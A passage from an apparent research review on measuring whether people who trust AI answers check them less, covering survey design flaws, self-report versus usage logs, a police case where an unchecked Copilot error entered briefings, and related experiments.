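- asking the AI how confident it is.

A list like this leaves less room for people to use their own definitions of checking. It also lets researchers separate strong checks from weak ones, such as asking the AI to rate itself. Only 14 of the 1,000 respondents said they always verify answers, and 39 said they never do.

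Researchers still have to decide how to combine the seven answers. Suppose they average them, scoring "never" as 1 and "always" as 5. A manager who always reviews the sources but never takes the other six steps averages 1.6, between "never" and "rarely". A manager who answers "sometimes" for all seven steps averages 3, although he may leave many AI answers unchecked. A person's highest score would be a better measure than the average of how often they check, and the number of different steps they take would better measure how thoroughly they check.

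### Questions that build in the answer

Some questions define trust as the opposite of checking. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested an AI tool that helps researchers find, summarise and report on published studies. The 63 participants, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, used it for about 15 minutes. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking".

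Islam and colleagues interpret an answer of 1 or 2 as meaning that the participant would verify the output, and an answer of 4 or 5 as willingness to accept it unchecked. Nineteen participants (30%) chose 1 or 2, and 22 (35%) chose 4 or 5. But a participant could choose 2 because they would check the summary, because they would throw it away, or because they think every published review needs a second reader, however good the tool is. A participant who chose 5 might still check because a supervisor requires it.

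The question is a reasonable way to find people who may be too willing to skip checks. It cannot show whether people who trust the tool more check it less, because a high rating already means that checking seems unnecessary to them. Testing that would take separate questions about trust and checking, so that any answer to one is compatible with any answer to the other. For example, a survey could ask "How likely is a summary from this tool to be accurate?" and "Of the last ten summaries you used, how many did you compare with the original papers?"

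The Russian Association of Managers combined trust and checking in a single answer option. According to CNews, 47% of senior managers tend to trust AI but check its conclusions. The news site Life.ru, in *Нейросеть — помощник, но не начальник*, describes the same 47% as inclined to trust AI's recommendations only after checking them. The CNews version fits the routine view, in which managers trust the tool and check as a precaution. Life.ru's is closer to the distrust view, since its managers don't believe an answer until they have checked it. Managers could have chosen the option for either reason.

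Trust scales can also include statements about reliance. The ten statements used in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* include "I would feel comfortable acting on the information" and "I would not hesitate to use the information". Someone who thinks highly of a tool but checks every answer might disagree with the second. This overlap between trust and reliance may partly explain why trust scores in that study predicted how often people followed the AI's advice.

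A Quinnipiac University poll asked Americans how much of the time they can trust AI-generated information. The Hill's *Many Americans share mistrust of artificial intelligence* reports that 51% chose "some of the time", 24% "hardly ever", 18% "most of the time" and 4% "almost all the time". One person who answers "some of the time" may moderately trust every answer, while another may completely trust some answers and not trust others at all. The second person has a much better idea of which answers to check.

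### What confidence refers to

"Confidence" is even harder to interpret than "trust", because surveys use it for several different things. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants rated whether they could trust an AI tool, whether they were confident in it, and whether it was reliable. The three ratings make up one trust score, so confidence here means confidence in the AI.

Warren and colleagues instead asked people how confident they were in their ability to evaluate the accuracy of AI answers. They report that 95% were at least somewhat confident, but all of the five answer options except "not at all confident" expressed some confidence. Forty-five percent were quite or extremely confident.

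*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people looking for health information, measured general trust in AI with 11 statements. A separate question measured how confident people were in "deciding when and whether to use LLMs", the language models behind chatbots. The study calls this "decision confidence", which readers could easily mistake for confidence in a final decision, such as whether to see a doctor.

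One of these kinds of confidence can rise while another falls. Suppose the tool advises the purchasing manager to drop a supplier, and she finds from the delivery records that it has mixed up two companies with similar names.

| Her confidence in | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| The AI tool | High | Lower |
| Her ability to assess the supplier without AI | Moderate | About the same |
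| Her ability to judge the tool's answers | Moderate | Higher |
| Her final decision about the supplier | Moderate | Higher |

If a survey asked a manager only how confident she was, the same check of an AI answer could seem to have raised or lowered her confidence. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by asking knowledge workers for three separate ratings.

 

Some tools also display their own confidence figure. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, aged 16 to 29, about what a label such as "85% confidence" would mean. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview. Two managers who see the same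 85% may therefore check differently, even if they trust the tool equally.

### Why calibration needs outcomes

A confidence rating cannot show whether someone is calibrated unless researchers also know how often the AI was right. Suppose the purchasing manager gives each of 50 recommendations a 90% chance of being right. If her confidence is accurate, about 45 should turn out to be right. If only 38 are, the tool's accuracy is 76%, and she is overconfident by 14 percentage points:

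90% − (38 ÷ 50) = 90% − 76% = 14 points.

If 45 had been right, the same ratings would have been perfectly calibrated. These cases would look the same in a survey that recorded only the 90%.

Whether she is overconfident also depends on what the 90% refers to. Suppose she checks the recommendations, catches eight of the 12 wrong ones, makes the right decision in those cases and follows the other 42 recommendations. Then 46 of her 50 decisions are right, or 92%. She is overconfident by 14 points if the 90% was her confidence in the tool, but underconfident by two points if it was her confidence in her decisions.

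An average can hide larger errors. Suppose 25 of the recommendations were about deliveries and all were right, while 25 were about contracts and 13 were right. She was underconfident by 10 points about deliveries and overconfident by 38 points about contracts. Her overconfidence still averages 14 points, but only the separate figures show that she should check the contract recommendations more.

A small sample can also make someone look overconfident by chance. If she had rated only ten recommendations at 90% and eight were right, she would seem overconfident by 10 points. But even if each recommendation had a 90% chance of being right, eight or fewer would be right about a quarter of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation for 38 right out of 50.

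Most trust ratings cannot be used in this calculation because a score such as 4 out of 5 does not correspond to any particular accuracy. A rating out of 100 looks more like a probability, but it is not one. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) includes a question about how trustworthy an adviser is, rated from 1 to 100. Someone could answer 90 because the adviser seems honest, without expecting 90% of its advice to be right. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about AI use, points out that a high or low trust score alone cannot establish good judgement.

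People's ratings of AI answers may barely reflect accuracy. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63. Their trust in right and wrong answers also differed very little until the researchers revealed which were right, when the gap became very large. Participants could respond to evidence about accuracy, but most could not tell whether an answer was right from reading it alone.

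People's confidence in their own understanding can also be a poor measure of what they have learned. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared four ways of using AI for learning tasks among 85 participants at European universities. Those who used a standard chatbot reported high understanding but learned the least. Their self-reports alone would have suggested that they had learned well.

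### How random error weakens a correlation

People sometimes answer the same survey question differently even when their opinion has not changed. A manager might rate her trust in an AI tool at 4 on Monday and 3 on Thursday. This random error makes a real relationship between trust and checking look weaker than it is, an effect called attenuation.

We can treat each survey score as a true level plus random error. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between people, so a reliability of 0.5 means half the variance is error. The covariance of two scores measures how far they vary together, and the standard deviation of each score measures how spread out it is. The correlation between the scores is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations.

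Random errors that are unrelated to each other, and to people's true levels, leave the covariance unchanged on average. But they spread the scores out. The true standard deviation equals the observed one multiplied by the square root of the reliability. Putting this into the formula for a correlation gives

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trust score × reliability of checking score).

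If the true correlation is −0.30 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the survey will on average show −0.30 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = −0.15.

When Lau and colleagues had people answer the five checking statements again, the reliability was 0.75 after one week and 0.66 after two. For single statements from the whole scale, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.71 after one week and from 0.36 to 0.64 after two. The participants were mostly young adults recruited in Singapore, and managers may be more or less consistent. But many workplace surveys measure trust and checking with one question each, so reliabilities near 0.5 are plausible.

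| Reliability of each score | A true −0.30 appears as | People needed for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | About 85 |
| 0.75 | −0.23 | About 150 |
| 0.5 | −0.15 | About 350 |
| 0.36 | −0.11 | About 670 |

Lau and colleagues also report a reliability of about 0.9 for the checking statements, based on how closely people's five answers agreed at one sitting. The lower figures are more relevant to a lasting habit because they include changes from week to week. But they understate reliability if some people did start checking more or less between the two surveys.

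Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how accurate their reliability figures are. An observed correlation of −0.15 becomes −0.30 if both reliabilities are 0.5, but only −0.19 if they are 0.8. The correction also widens the margin of error. If Pyae's two questions each had a reliability of 0.5, the correlation of −0.12 among attentive chatbot users would become −0.24, with an interval from −0.56 to 0.08. The weak correlation in that survey could therefore be a moderate negative relationship reduced by attenuation, but the corrected result would still be compatible with no relationship.

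### Biases that push the correlation up or down

Random error moves a correlation towards zero, but other errors can change its sign. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which is called agreement bias. If a survey includes "I trust AI answers" and "I double-check AI answers", these people will seem both trusting and careful. This makes the correlation between trust and checking more positive, which can hide a tendency for trusting people to check less.

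The bias works the other way if the second statement is "I use AI answers without checking them". Researchers reverse the scores for such a statement, so agreement counts as less checking. People who agree with everything then seem to trust AI more and check it less, which makes the correlation between trust and checking more negative.

The effect can be large. Suppose the true correlation is −0.30, and the tendency to agree adds one-fifth to the variance of both scores. With both statements worded positively, the observed correlation is

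(−0.30 + 0.20) ÷ 1.20 = −0.08.

With the checking statement reversed, it is

(−0.30 − 0.20) ÷ 1.20 = −0.42.

The same managers would seem to show almost no relationship in one survey and a fairly strong one in the other. An equal number of positive and reversed statements in each scale would largely cancel the bias. Lau and colleagues word all their statements in the same direction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reverses two of its ten trust statements, which removes only part of the bias.

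Warren and colleagues' survey contains a possible sign of agreement bias. The average response was 3.41 out of 5 for "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy" and 3.12 for "I don't fact-check AI responses unless the information seems obviously false". If these statements were exact opposites, the averages should add up to 6, but they add up to 6.53. However, the statements are not quite opposites, because someone who often sees obviously false answers could agree with both.

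People who give the same answer to every question, as five did in Pyae's survey, have a similar effect. Someone who chooses 5 throughout looks trusting and careful, or trusting and careless if the checking statement is reversed. Choosing 3 throughout has little effect if the averages are near 3. But if most people score above 3 on both questions, someone who always chooses 3 is below average on both and makes the correlation more positive.

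Shared-method bias arises when two measures come from the same person answering the same questionnaire. A general liking for AI, for example, may affect every answer. Islam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 between trust in unchecked output and the time people expected the tool to save. Nobody had completed a full review with the tool, so the researchers think the time estimates partly reflected a general attitude to AI. People also could not answer that the tool would save no time, because the question did not include that option.

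Shared-method bias often makes correlations more positive, because whatever raises one answer raises the other. But it can make the correlation between trust and checking more negative. A manager who wants to seem careful may exaggerate her checking and play down her trust. Another may say she trusts the tool and then, to be consistent, say she rarely checks it.

The order of the questions can add to this. Kelley and colleagues asked how trustworthy AI results were before they asked about mistakes, and only 11% of respondents considered the results very trustworthy. If the questions about mistakes had come first, people who had just described catching errors might have given lower trust ratings, which would have strengthened any negative relationship between trust and checking.

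Lau and colleagues tested whether people who like to present themselves well claim to think more critically about AI. They found almost no relationship (0.01) among 290 US adults who use AI. But these adults were answering strangers online, and a manager has more reason to exaggerate how much they check when their employer both requires checks and runs the survey.

Lau and colleagues' two larger surveys also show how unstable weak correlations can be. Both compared critical thinking about AI with positive attitudes to AI, measured partly by agreement with the statement "I trust artificial intelligence". The correlation was −0.13 in the survey of 376 US adults. In the other survey, whose 290 respondents all used AI, it was 0.14 and not statistically significant. Critical thinking on this scale includes learning how AI works and considering its ethics, so neither result is a direct test of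 checking. The change of sign may reflect the different samples or chance.

Recording what people do removes some of these biases. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) used mouse tracking to record when participants checked a chatbot's citations, and found that more checking was associated with lower trust in the answers. A tendency to agree with survey statements could not have produced this result, because participants did not report their own checking.

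## Whether people check as often as they say

Suppose the purchasing manager says in a survey that she checks AI recommendations most of the time, but the tool's log shows that she opened the delivery records for only 12 of the last 40. She may be exaggerating or misremembering, or she may have made other checks that the log doesn't record.

To find out whether people check AI answers as often as they say, researchers would have to compare people's accounts of their checking with a record of what the same people did. None of the studies below makes this comparison for AI answers, either for managers or for anyone else. Kelley and colleagues note that little research has examined how people check AI output in everyday settings. The closest evidence comes from studies that compare self-reports of other digital habits with logs, and from logs of AI use by people who were not asked how often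 they check.

### How well people recall digital habits

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that asked people how much they used digital media and also logged their use. Most of the studies were about phones. Across 66 comparisons involving 52,007 people, the correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38. People who reported more use tended to use more, but logged use accounted for only about 14% of the variation in what they reported.

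People also estimated the amount poorly. In 49 comparisons of reported and logged averages, only three reported averages were within 5% of the logged one. Of the rest, 23 were too high and 23 were too low.

Self-reports can be wrong about how much people do something and still show who does it more. In one study of 45 people, participants reported an average of 73 minutes and logs recorded an average of four, yet the correlation between reported and logged times was 0.87. A firm needs accurate amounts to know what share of AI answers its managers check, but to learn whether managers who trust AI check less, it mainly needs reports that rank managers correctly.

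The correlation of 0.38 suggests that many reports would not do so. If managers report their checking about as accurately as people report their media use, and their errors are unrelated to trust, a true correlation of −0.30 between trust and checking would shrink to about −0.11 (−0.30 × 0.38), even if trust were measured perfectly.

Parry and colleagues explain that people struggle to recall things they do often and between other activities, because the occasions are hard to tell apart. Glancing over an AI answer is that kind of habit. Managers may remember their most thorough checks, such as calling the warehouse about a delivery, better than people remember how often they pick up their phones, because those checks are easier to tell apart.

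The errors may also be related to trust. Several of the studies found that people's accuracy depended partly on how much they used media. Managers who use AI heavily may be worse than others at judging how often they check its answers, and they may also trust it more. In that case, the errors could make the correlation between trust and checking look stronger, weaker or reversed.

### Clicks on the sources under AI summaries

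Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) describes the browsing records of 900 US adults who had installed a tracking app. They made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, and 12,593 of these returned a page with an AI summary above the usual results. Most summaries (88%) cited at least three sources, but people clicked a link in the summary on only 1% of their visits to these pages.

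People seem to click the links in AI summaries far less often than they say they do. In the Reuters Institute survey, 70% of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they click the links at least sometimes. Pew's 1% is a share of visits rather than people, but its other numbers allow a rough comparison. About 522 of the 900 adults in Pew's data saw at least one summary that month. If each search was one visit, they clicked about 126 summary links in total. At most, then, about a quarter of them clicked a link, or just over a third if Pew rounded the 1% down from nearly 1.5%.

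Some people probably overstate how often they open the sources. But the two studies covered different people, and someone who clicks a link every few months could fairly answer "sometimes". People may also have clicked links on devices that Pew did not track.

Pew Research Center's method will have missed some clicks. The center reran the searches in April to find out which links had appeared, but the summaries could have changed by then. It recorded only the first three sources in each summary and looked only at the next page each person visited, so someone who ran a second search and then opened a source would not count as having clicked.

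People can also check a summary by opening an ordinary search result, which they did on 8% of visits. Adding this to the earlier figure gives 9%, though many of these people were probably just looking for a website. On pages without a summary, people clicked a result on 15% of visits. They also ended their browsing session more often after seeing a summary (26%, against 16% without one), which is consistent with accepting the answer.

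It may have been reasonable to accept the answer without opening its sources. Many searches are about things that hardly matter, such as a film's running time, and the cost-benefit account predicts that people will rarely check those answers. The 1% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a manager opens the sources before dropping a supplier.

### Questions and fact-checks in conversations

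Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. Software recorded whether each conversation contained any of 11 behaviours, including checking facts, questioning Claude's reasoning and pointing out missing context.

The share of conversations in which users questioned Claude's reasoning can be worked out from two comparisons. Users who built on Claude's answers were 5.6 times as likely to do so as users who took the first answer and moved on. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* gives the same difference as 14.7 percentage points. If the lower rate is r, then

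5.6r − r = 14.7,

so r is 3.2% and the higher rate is 17.9%. Users built on the answers in 85.7% of conversations, which makes the overall rate about 16%. The same calculation gives about 20% for pointing out missing context.

These rates do not contradict the surveys. Three-quarters of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they check at least sometimes, and if every Claude user questioned one conversation in six, all of them could truthfully say the same. Of the 890 respondents, 250 said they check but did not say how often.

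The 16% also doesn't measure how often people check answers. A conversation with 20 answers counts in full if the user questioned just one of them. Questioning here means asking Claude to explain its rationale, which is a weak check. Anthropic also left out people who asked one question, took the answer and left, though they may have questioned Claude least.

Users checked less in conversations where Claude produced something such as a document, code or an app. The share who checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower than in other conversations, and the share who questioned the reasoning was 3.1 points (about a fifth) lower. Yet these users gave more instructions at the start and were 14.7 points more likely to clarify what they wanted.

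Anthropic suggests that polished work may look as if it needs no checking, or that accuracy may matter less for things like the design of an app. Users may also have tested the code or shown the document to a colleague outside the conversation. If so, some of the most thoroughly checked work would appear to be among the least checked. For example, a manager might request a full report on a supplier, ask no questions about it in the chat, then spend an hour comparing it with her own files.

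### What logs miss

Most logs cover one tool, while people check answers wherever the evidence is. They can also record a check that did not really happen.

| What the manager does with a recommendation | What the tool's log shows | Did she check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the cited delivery record and compares the dates | A click | Yes |
| Opens the cited record and closes it at once | A click | Barely |
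| Finds the same record in another window | Nothing | Yes |
| Asks a colleague at the warehouse | Nothing | Yes |
| Remembers that the supplier has moved, and rejects the answer | A rejection | Yes |
| Reads it carefully and finds nothing wrong | An acceptance | Yes |
| Accepts it unread | An acceptance | No |
| Rewrites a clumsy sentence | An edit | No |

Review time is also an imperfect measure of checking. When a recommendation stays on screen for ten minutes, the manager may have been reading it or may have been away from the desk. Parry and colleagues warn that tracking software can mistake background activity for active use, and that people may behave differently when they know they are being tracked.

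Edits are an especially misleading measure of checking because they also depend on how often the tool is right. Suppose one manager checks all 100 answers from a tool that is right 90% of the time and corrects the ten wrong ones. Another checks 25 of 100 answers from a tool that is right 60% of the time and also corrects ten. Both logs contain ten corrections, although the first manager checked four times as many answers.

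Using managers' edits to AI answers to measure checking could create a false link between trust and checking. People tend to trust better tools more, and better tools need fewer corrections. A firm's most trusting managers would therefore seem to check least, even if everyone checked equally.

Closer observation can detect some checking that ordinary logs miss. O'Brien and colleagues cite laboratory studies of software developers using AI. One found that they spent a substantial share of their time verifying its suggestions, and another combined eye tracking with logs from the programming software. Eye tracking can show that someone read a passage twice and changed nothing, but not whether they compared it with something they already knew.

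### Why managers may overstate or understate their checking

Responsible managers are supposed to check AI answers, so they have a reason to say they do. If the firm requires checks, a manager who reports skipping them admits breaking a rule. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents checked to avoid looking stupid when other people read the work. The same worry could lead someone to say they had checked when they hadn't.

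A manager can also overstate her checking without meaning to. She will probably have a clearer memory of the day she found that the tool had confused two suppliers than of the 30 recommendations she approved between meetings. But about half the employees surveyed about the human resources search tool said they rarely or never clicked its sources.

Managers may understate their checking because they don't notice routine checks. O'Brien and colleagues found something similar in researchers' accounts of using AI to write code. Some researchers said only that they had looked at a chart the code had drawn, though they must have run the code to get it. O'Brien and colleagues counted only the steps that people described, so the share who ran the code was higher than the 53% who said so. Similarly, a manager who spots a wrong address because she knows the supplier has moved may not think of that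 as checking.

Managers probably overstate how often they make the deliberate checks their employers expect, such as opening the records, and understate how often they quickly check an answer against memory. Nobody appears to have measured which error is larger.

How accurately managers report their checking may depend on how much they trust the tool. A manager who doubts it may check deliberately and remember doing so, while one who trusts it may make the same checks out of habit and forget them. Trusting managers would then report fewer checks in a survey, even though both groups had checked equally often.

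### The football match that never happened

Leaders can also give a wrong account because their staff have not told them what happened. In October 2025, a safety advisory group convened by Birmingham City Council decided to ban fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. It acted largely on advice from West Midlands Police. A police document prepared for the group a week later mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place.

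According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs on 1 December that the ban was based on "a very careful assessment". He said the false match came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told them that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. It had in fact come from Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

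According to Guildford's (2026) letter to the committee, the force's intelligence manager ran the Copilot search on 5 September and emailed the results that day to the Silver Commander, who noted them in his tactical plan for the match. The intelligence manager also reported them at a meeting on 17 September, and the false match then went into the document of 23 October. In those seven weeks, nobody corrected the claim, though a list of past fixtures would have disproved it. Guildford wrote that he learned of the Copilot search on 9 January.

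The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about staff's unauthorised use of Copilot before he gave evidence. But others in the force knew about it by 6 January, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out. It also found that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence" on the information it received.

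The false match cannot have caused the original ban, since the document came afterwards. But the police had already sent the group claims about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, and some of those claims also came from an AI search. The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* reports that the police inspectorate found eight inaccuracies in the force's report to the group.

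The police watchdog, the IOPC, announced in August 2026 that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a member of staff. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The allegations may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

If a survey had asked Guildford in December whether his force used AI, he would probably have said no and believed it. Asking him to be honest or promising him anonymity would not have corrected his answer. One case cannot show how often this happens, especially since MPs would have had little reason to investigate an accurate briefing. But senior managers often describe checks that other people were supposed to make, and their answers can be no more accurate than what those people tell them.

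The correction depended on records of who had searched for what, and when. The committee found it harder to establish exactly what Dutch police had said in a conversation about the Amsterdam match, because the force had not kept an officer's handwritten notes of it.

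## Comparing people and comparing tasks

Anna and Ben are managers who use the same AI tool, Anna for contracts and Ben for meeting notes. On a scale from 1 to 5, each rates how much they trust its answers on two kinds of task.

| Manager and task | Trust | Share of answers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, complex contracts | 3 | 90% |
| Anna, standard contracts | 5 | 70% |
| Ben, notes of client meetings | 1 | 50% |
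| Ben, notes of team meetings | 3 | 30% |

The two managers, Anna and Ben, each check less on tasks where they trust the tool more, by 10 percentage points for each extra point of trust. But Anna, whose average trust is 4, checks 80% of answers, while Ben, whose average trust is 2, checks 40%. Comparing the two managers therefore gives the opposite pattern, with checking rising by 20 percentage points for each extra point of trust.

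The distrust view explains why Anna checks complex contracts more than standard ones. The routine view, in its cost-benefit form, explains why she checks more than Ben, since a bad contract does more harm than a bad note. Neither comparison tests whether checking builds trust, because that would require tracking Anna's trust over time.

In a survey that treated the four rows as four different people, checking would rise by 5 points for each point of trust, with a correlation of 0.32. That pattern doesn't describe how the managers treat their own tasks or how they differ from each other.

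### How a negative result and a null result can both be true

The pattern for each manager is

share checked = usual share − 10 × (trust in this kind of answer − average trust).

For Anna's standard contracts, this gives 80 − 10 × (5 − 4) = 70%. The usual share can differ between people for reasons unrelated to trust.

Suppose Ben starts using the tool for contracts too. His trust ratings stay at 1 and 3, but he now checks 90% and 70% of the answers, 40 points more at each level. He and Anna both check 80% on average, although her average trust is still two points higher. General trust no longer predicts checking, but both managers still check less on the tasks where they trust the tool more.

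Lee and colleagues found the same combination among knowledge workers, who thought less critically when they had more confidence in AI for the task, but whose critical thinking had no clear relationship with their general trust in AI. Pyae asked each chatbot user about trust and checking only once, and in general terms. The near-zero correlation in that survey could therefore occur even if each person checked less on the tasks where they trusted AI more.

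Differences in how people use a rating scale can also hide a relationship. If Anna rates generously, her 3 may mean the same as Ben's 1. In the example where both handle contracts, they would then be behaving identically, and the gap in their average trust would reflect only how they use the scale. Comparing each person's ratings only with their own other ratings avoids this problem.

Lee and colleagues' coefficient for task confidence mixes differences between one worker's tasks with differences between workers who rate AI highly in general and those who don't. This is because their statistical model included a baseline for each participant but used the raw confidence ratings. The researchers could separate the two kinds of difference by entering each worker's average rating as one predictor and each rating's difference from that average as another. Anna's ratings of 3 and 5, for example,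 would become −1 and +1.

### What else could link trust and checking

Even a correct comparison can mislead if something else affects both trust and checking. Several things could do this among managers.

| What differs | How it could affect trust | How it could affect checking | False relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Experts notice more errors, so they trust AI less | Experts find checking easier, so they do more | Negative |
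| Seniority | Senior managers see answers that staff have already corrected | They leave checking to their staff | Negative |
| Stakes | People say they trust AI less when a mistake would be serious | They check more | Negative |
| Workload | Busy managers value a tool that saves time, and rate it highly | They have less time to check | Negative |
| Company rules | Managers trust a tool because the firm has approved it | The firm requires checks | Positive |

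The directions in the table are plausible, but some could reverse. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) studied people checking data-driven articles. AI and data professionals used AI as little as possible to stay in control of the analysis, while some participants who knew less about data were far more willing to hand the work over. That fits the first row. But experience with AI can also make people more confident in it. Akgun and Toker found that students with more confidence in working with AI had more practical experience of it. That experience was linked to critical thinking only through how the students divided work with the tool and how actively they reworked its output.

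According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both experts and novices monitor automation too little when they have several tasks at once, and simple practice does not fix this.

Comparing one manager's tasks removes the effects of things that stay the same across them, such as her seniority or a rule that covers all her work, but not the effects of things that vary by task. For example, Anna may trust the tool more on standard contracts and check its answers less, but she may be checking less because those contracts are worth less money.

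Managers also choose when to use AI. If Anna used it only where she trusted it, all her ratings would be 4 or 5, and they would vary too little for us to learn much about her checking. A more complicated way of choosing can make trust and checking appear related when they aren't.

Suppose Anna has 100 tasks. She trusts AI on 50 of them, and its answers are easy to check on 25 of those 50 and on 25 of the rest. She checks all the answers that are easy to check and no others, whether or not she trusts them. If she used AI for every task, she would check half the answers she trusts and half of those she doesn't.

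But she avoids AI on the 25 tasks where she neither trusts it nor can easily check it. Among the other 75, she checks 25 of the 50 answers she trusts and all 25 she doesn't. A survey of her AI use would find a correlation of −0.50 between trust and checking, although trust never affects whether she checks an answer. Lee and colleagues asked only about tasks for which people had used AI, so choosing when to use AI in this way could explain part of the negative relationship they found.

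### Experiments that changed trust

Experiments can rule out most of these explanations by randomly assigning people to conditions that should raise or lower their trust, but few have also measured checking. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people deal with wrong AI answers. The review classifies two of the 18 studies in its summary table as examining scepticism, six as examining checking, and none as examining both.

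Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey measured both trust and checking in an older automation experiment, *Misuse of automation*. They had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid diagnosed it. Students could confirm the diagnosis at once or first click on tank levels, flow rates and graphs to check it. The researchers told all the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should always check it.

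Half the students worked with the aid for four half-hour blocks. Some of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start, while the others saw only correct ones until the end. The early error sharply lowered trust, which recovered slowly but never reached the other group's level. Students who had seen the error opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to check the later, correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% in the other group. This supports the distrust view, though the early error could also have reminded students of the instruction to check.

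The results from the group without an early error fit the routine view better. Their trust rose over the first three blocks as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, but they did not check significantly less. They may have been following the instruction, or two hours may have been too short for the habit to weaken. Since both groups checked nearly everything, the experiment also provides little evidence about managers who start out checking half of the AI's answers.

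In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey showed some of their 24 participants an aid missing faults during training and only warned others that it might fail. Those who had seen the misses later checked more closely whether the aid had missed an alarm, but did not check its diagnoses more. This supports a narrow form of the distrust view, in which people watch for the kind of error they have met before. With such a small sample, though, the experiment could easily have missed an effect on how participants checked diagnoses.

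General warnings about AI have had weak and mixed effects. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. In another, information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, helping people check for errors in three kinds of task. In Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment, the warning that increased checking also told people that checking the ratings was essential. A manager may need to be told to check, or to know what to look for, before distrust changes what she does.

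Checking can also change a lot while trust appears to stay the same. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 US graduates without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer. Half the AI answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding, and the software logged both.

The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to see no information about the AI's uncertainty and another 48 to see a diagram. The diagram split each answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty figure for each. It reduced the chance of clicking a link from 55.7% to 31.8% and the chance of searching the web from 34.2% to 24.7%. Average confidence in the AI's answers did not differ significantly between the groups (3.58 out of 5 without the diagram and 3.44 with it).

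If people checked only because they distrusted the answers, confidence should have risen when checking fell. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest instead that the diagram let people judge an answer without leaving the page. That fits the cost-benefit account, since an outside check seems less worthwhile when an answer is easier to judge. But in a later, unplanned analysis, the same researchers found that confidence in the AI was 3.24 without the diagram and 3.52 with it, so the diagram may have raised trust a little.

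### Experiments that changed checking

If checking builds trust in good tools, making people check should change how much they trust the tool afterwards. The closest recent test is an experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), although it required people to reflect, which is not quite the same as checking. They recruited 214 people online for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, an AI produced a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error.

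Participants rated how ready the AI's work was to use, then rated it again after one of four treatments. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth clicked to proceed.

People who looked for assumptions revised their ratings more often than those who clicked to proceed. The effect was small and no longer significant once the researchers accounted for differences between participants and tasks. More importantly, the researchers counted revisions in either direction, so the result can't show whether reflection made people trust the AI more, and it supports none of the three views.

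In separate interviews with 12 people, the exercises led some participants back to source documents they had barely looked at. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to start checking it, then realised that the AI seemed to have assumed access to information that wasn't in the source. Forced reflection can lead to checking, but an experiment on trust would need to record which participants checked and what they found.

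Jones and colleagues came closer to testing what people learn from a check, because they varied whether participants saw the correct answer after each conversation with an AI assistant. When participants saw it, they followed an assistant 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. When they didn't see it, the rates were 38% and 48%, respectively.

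This supports the view that evidence from checks shapes trust, insofar as reliance reflects trust. But the researchers supplied the evidence, so participants did not have to decide to look for it. Jones and colleagues also found that reliance tended to start high and fall when participants learned of errors. Feedback may therefore have preserved trust in the good assistant more than it increased that trust.

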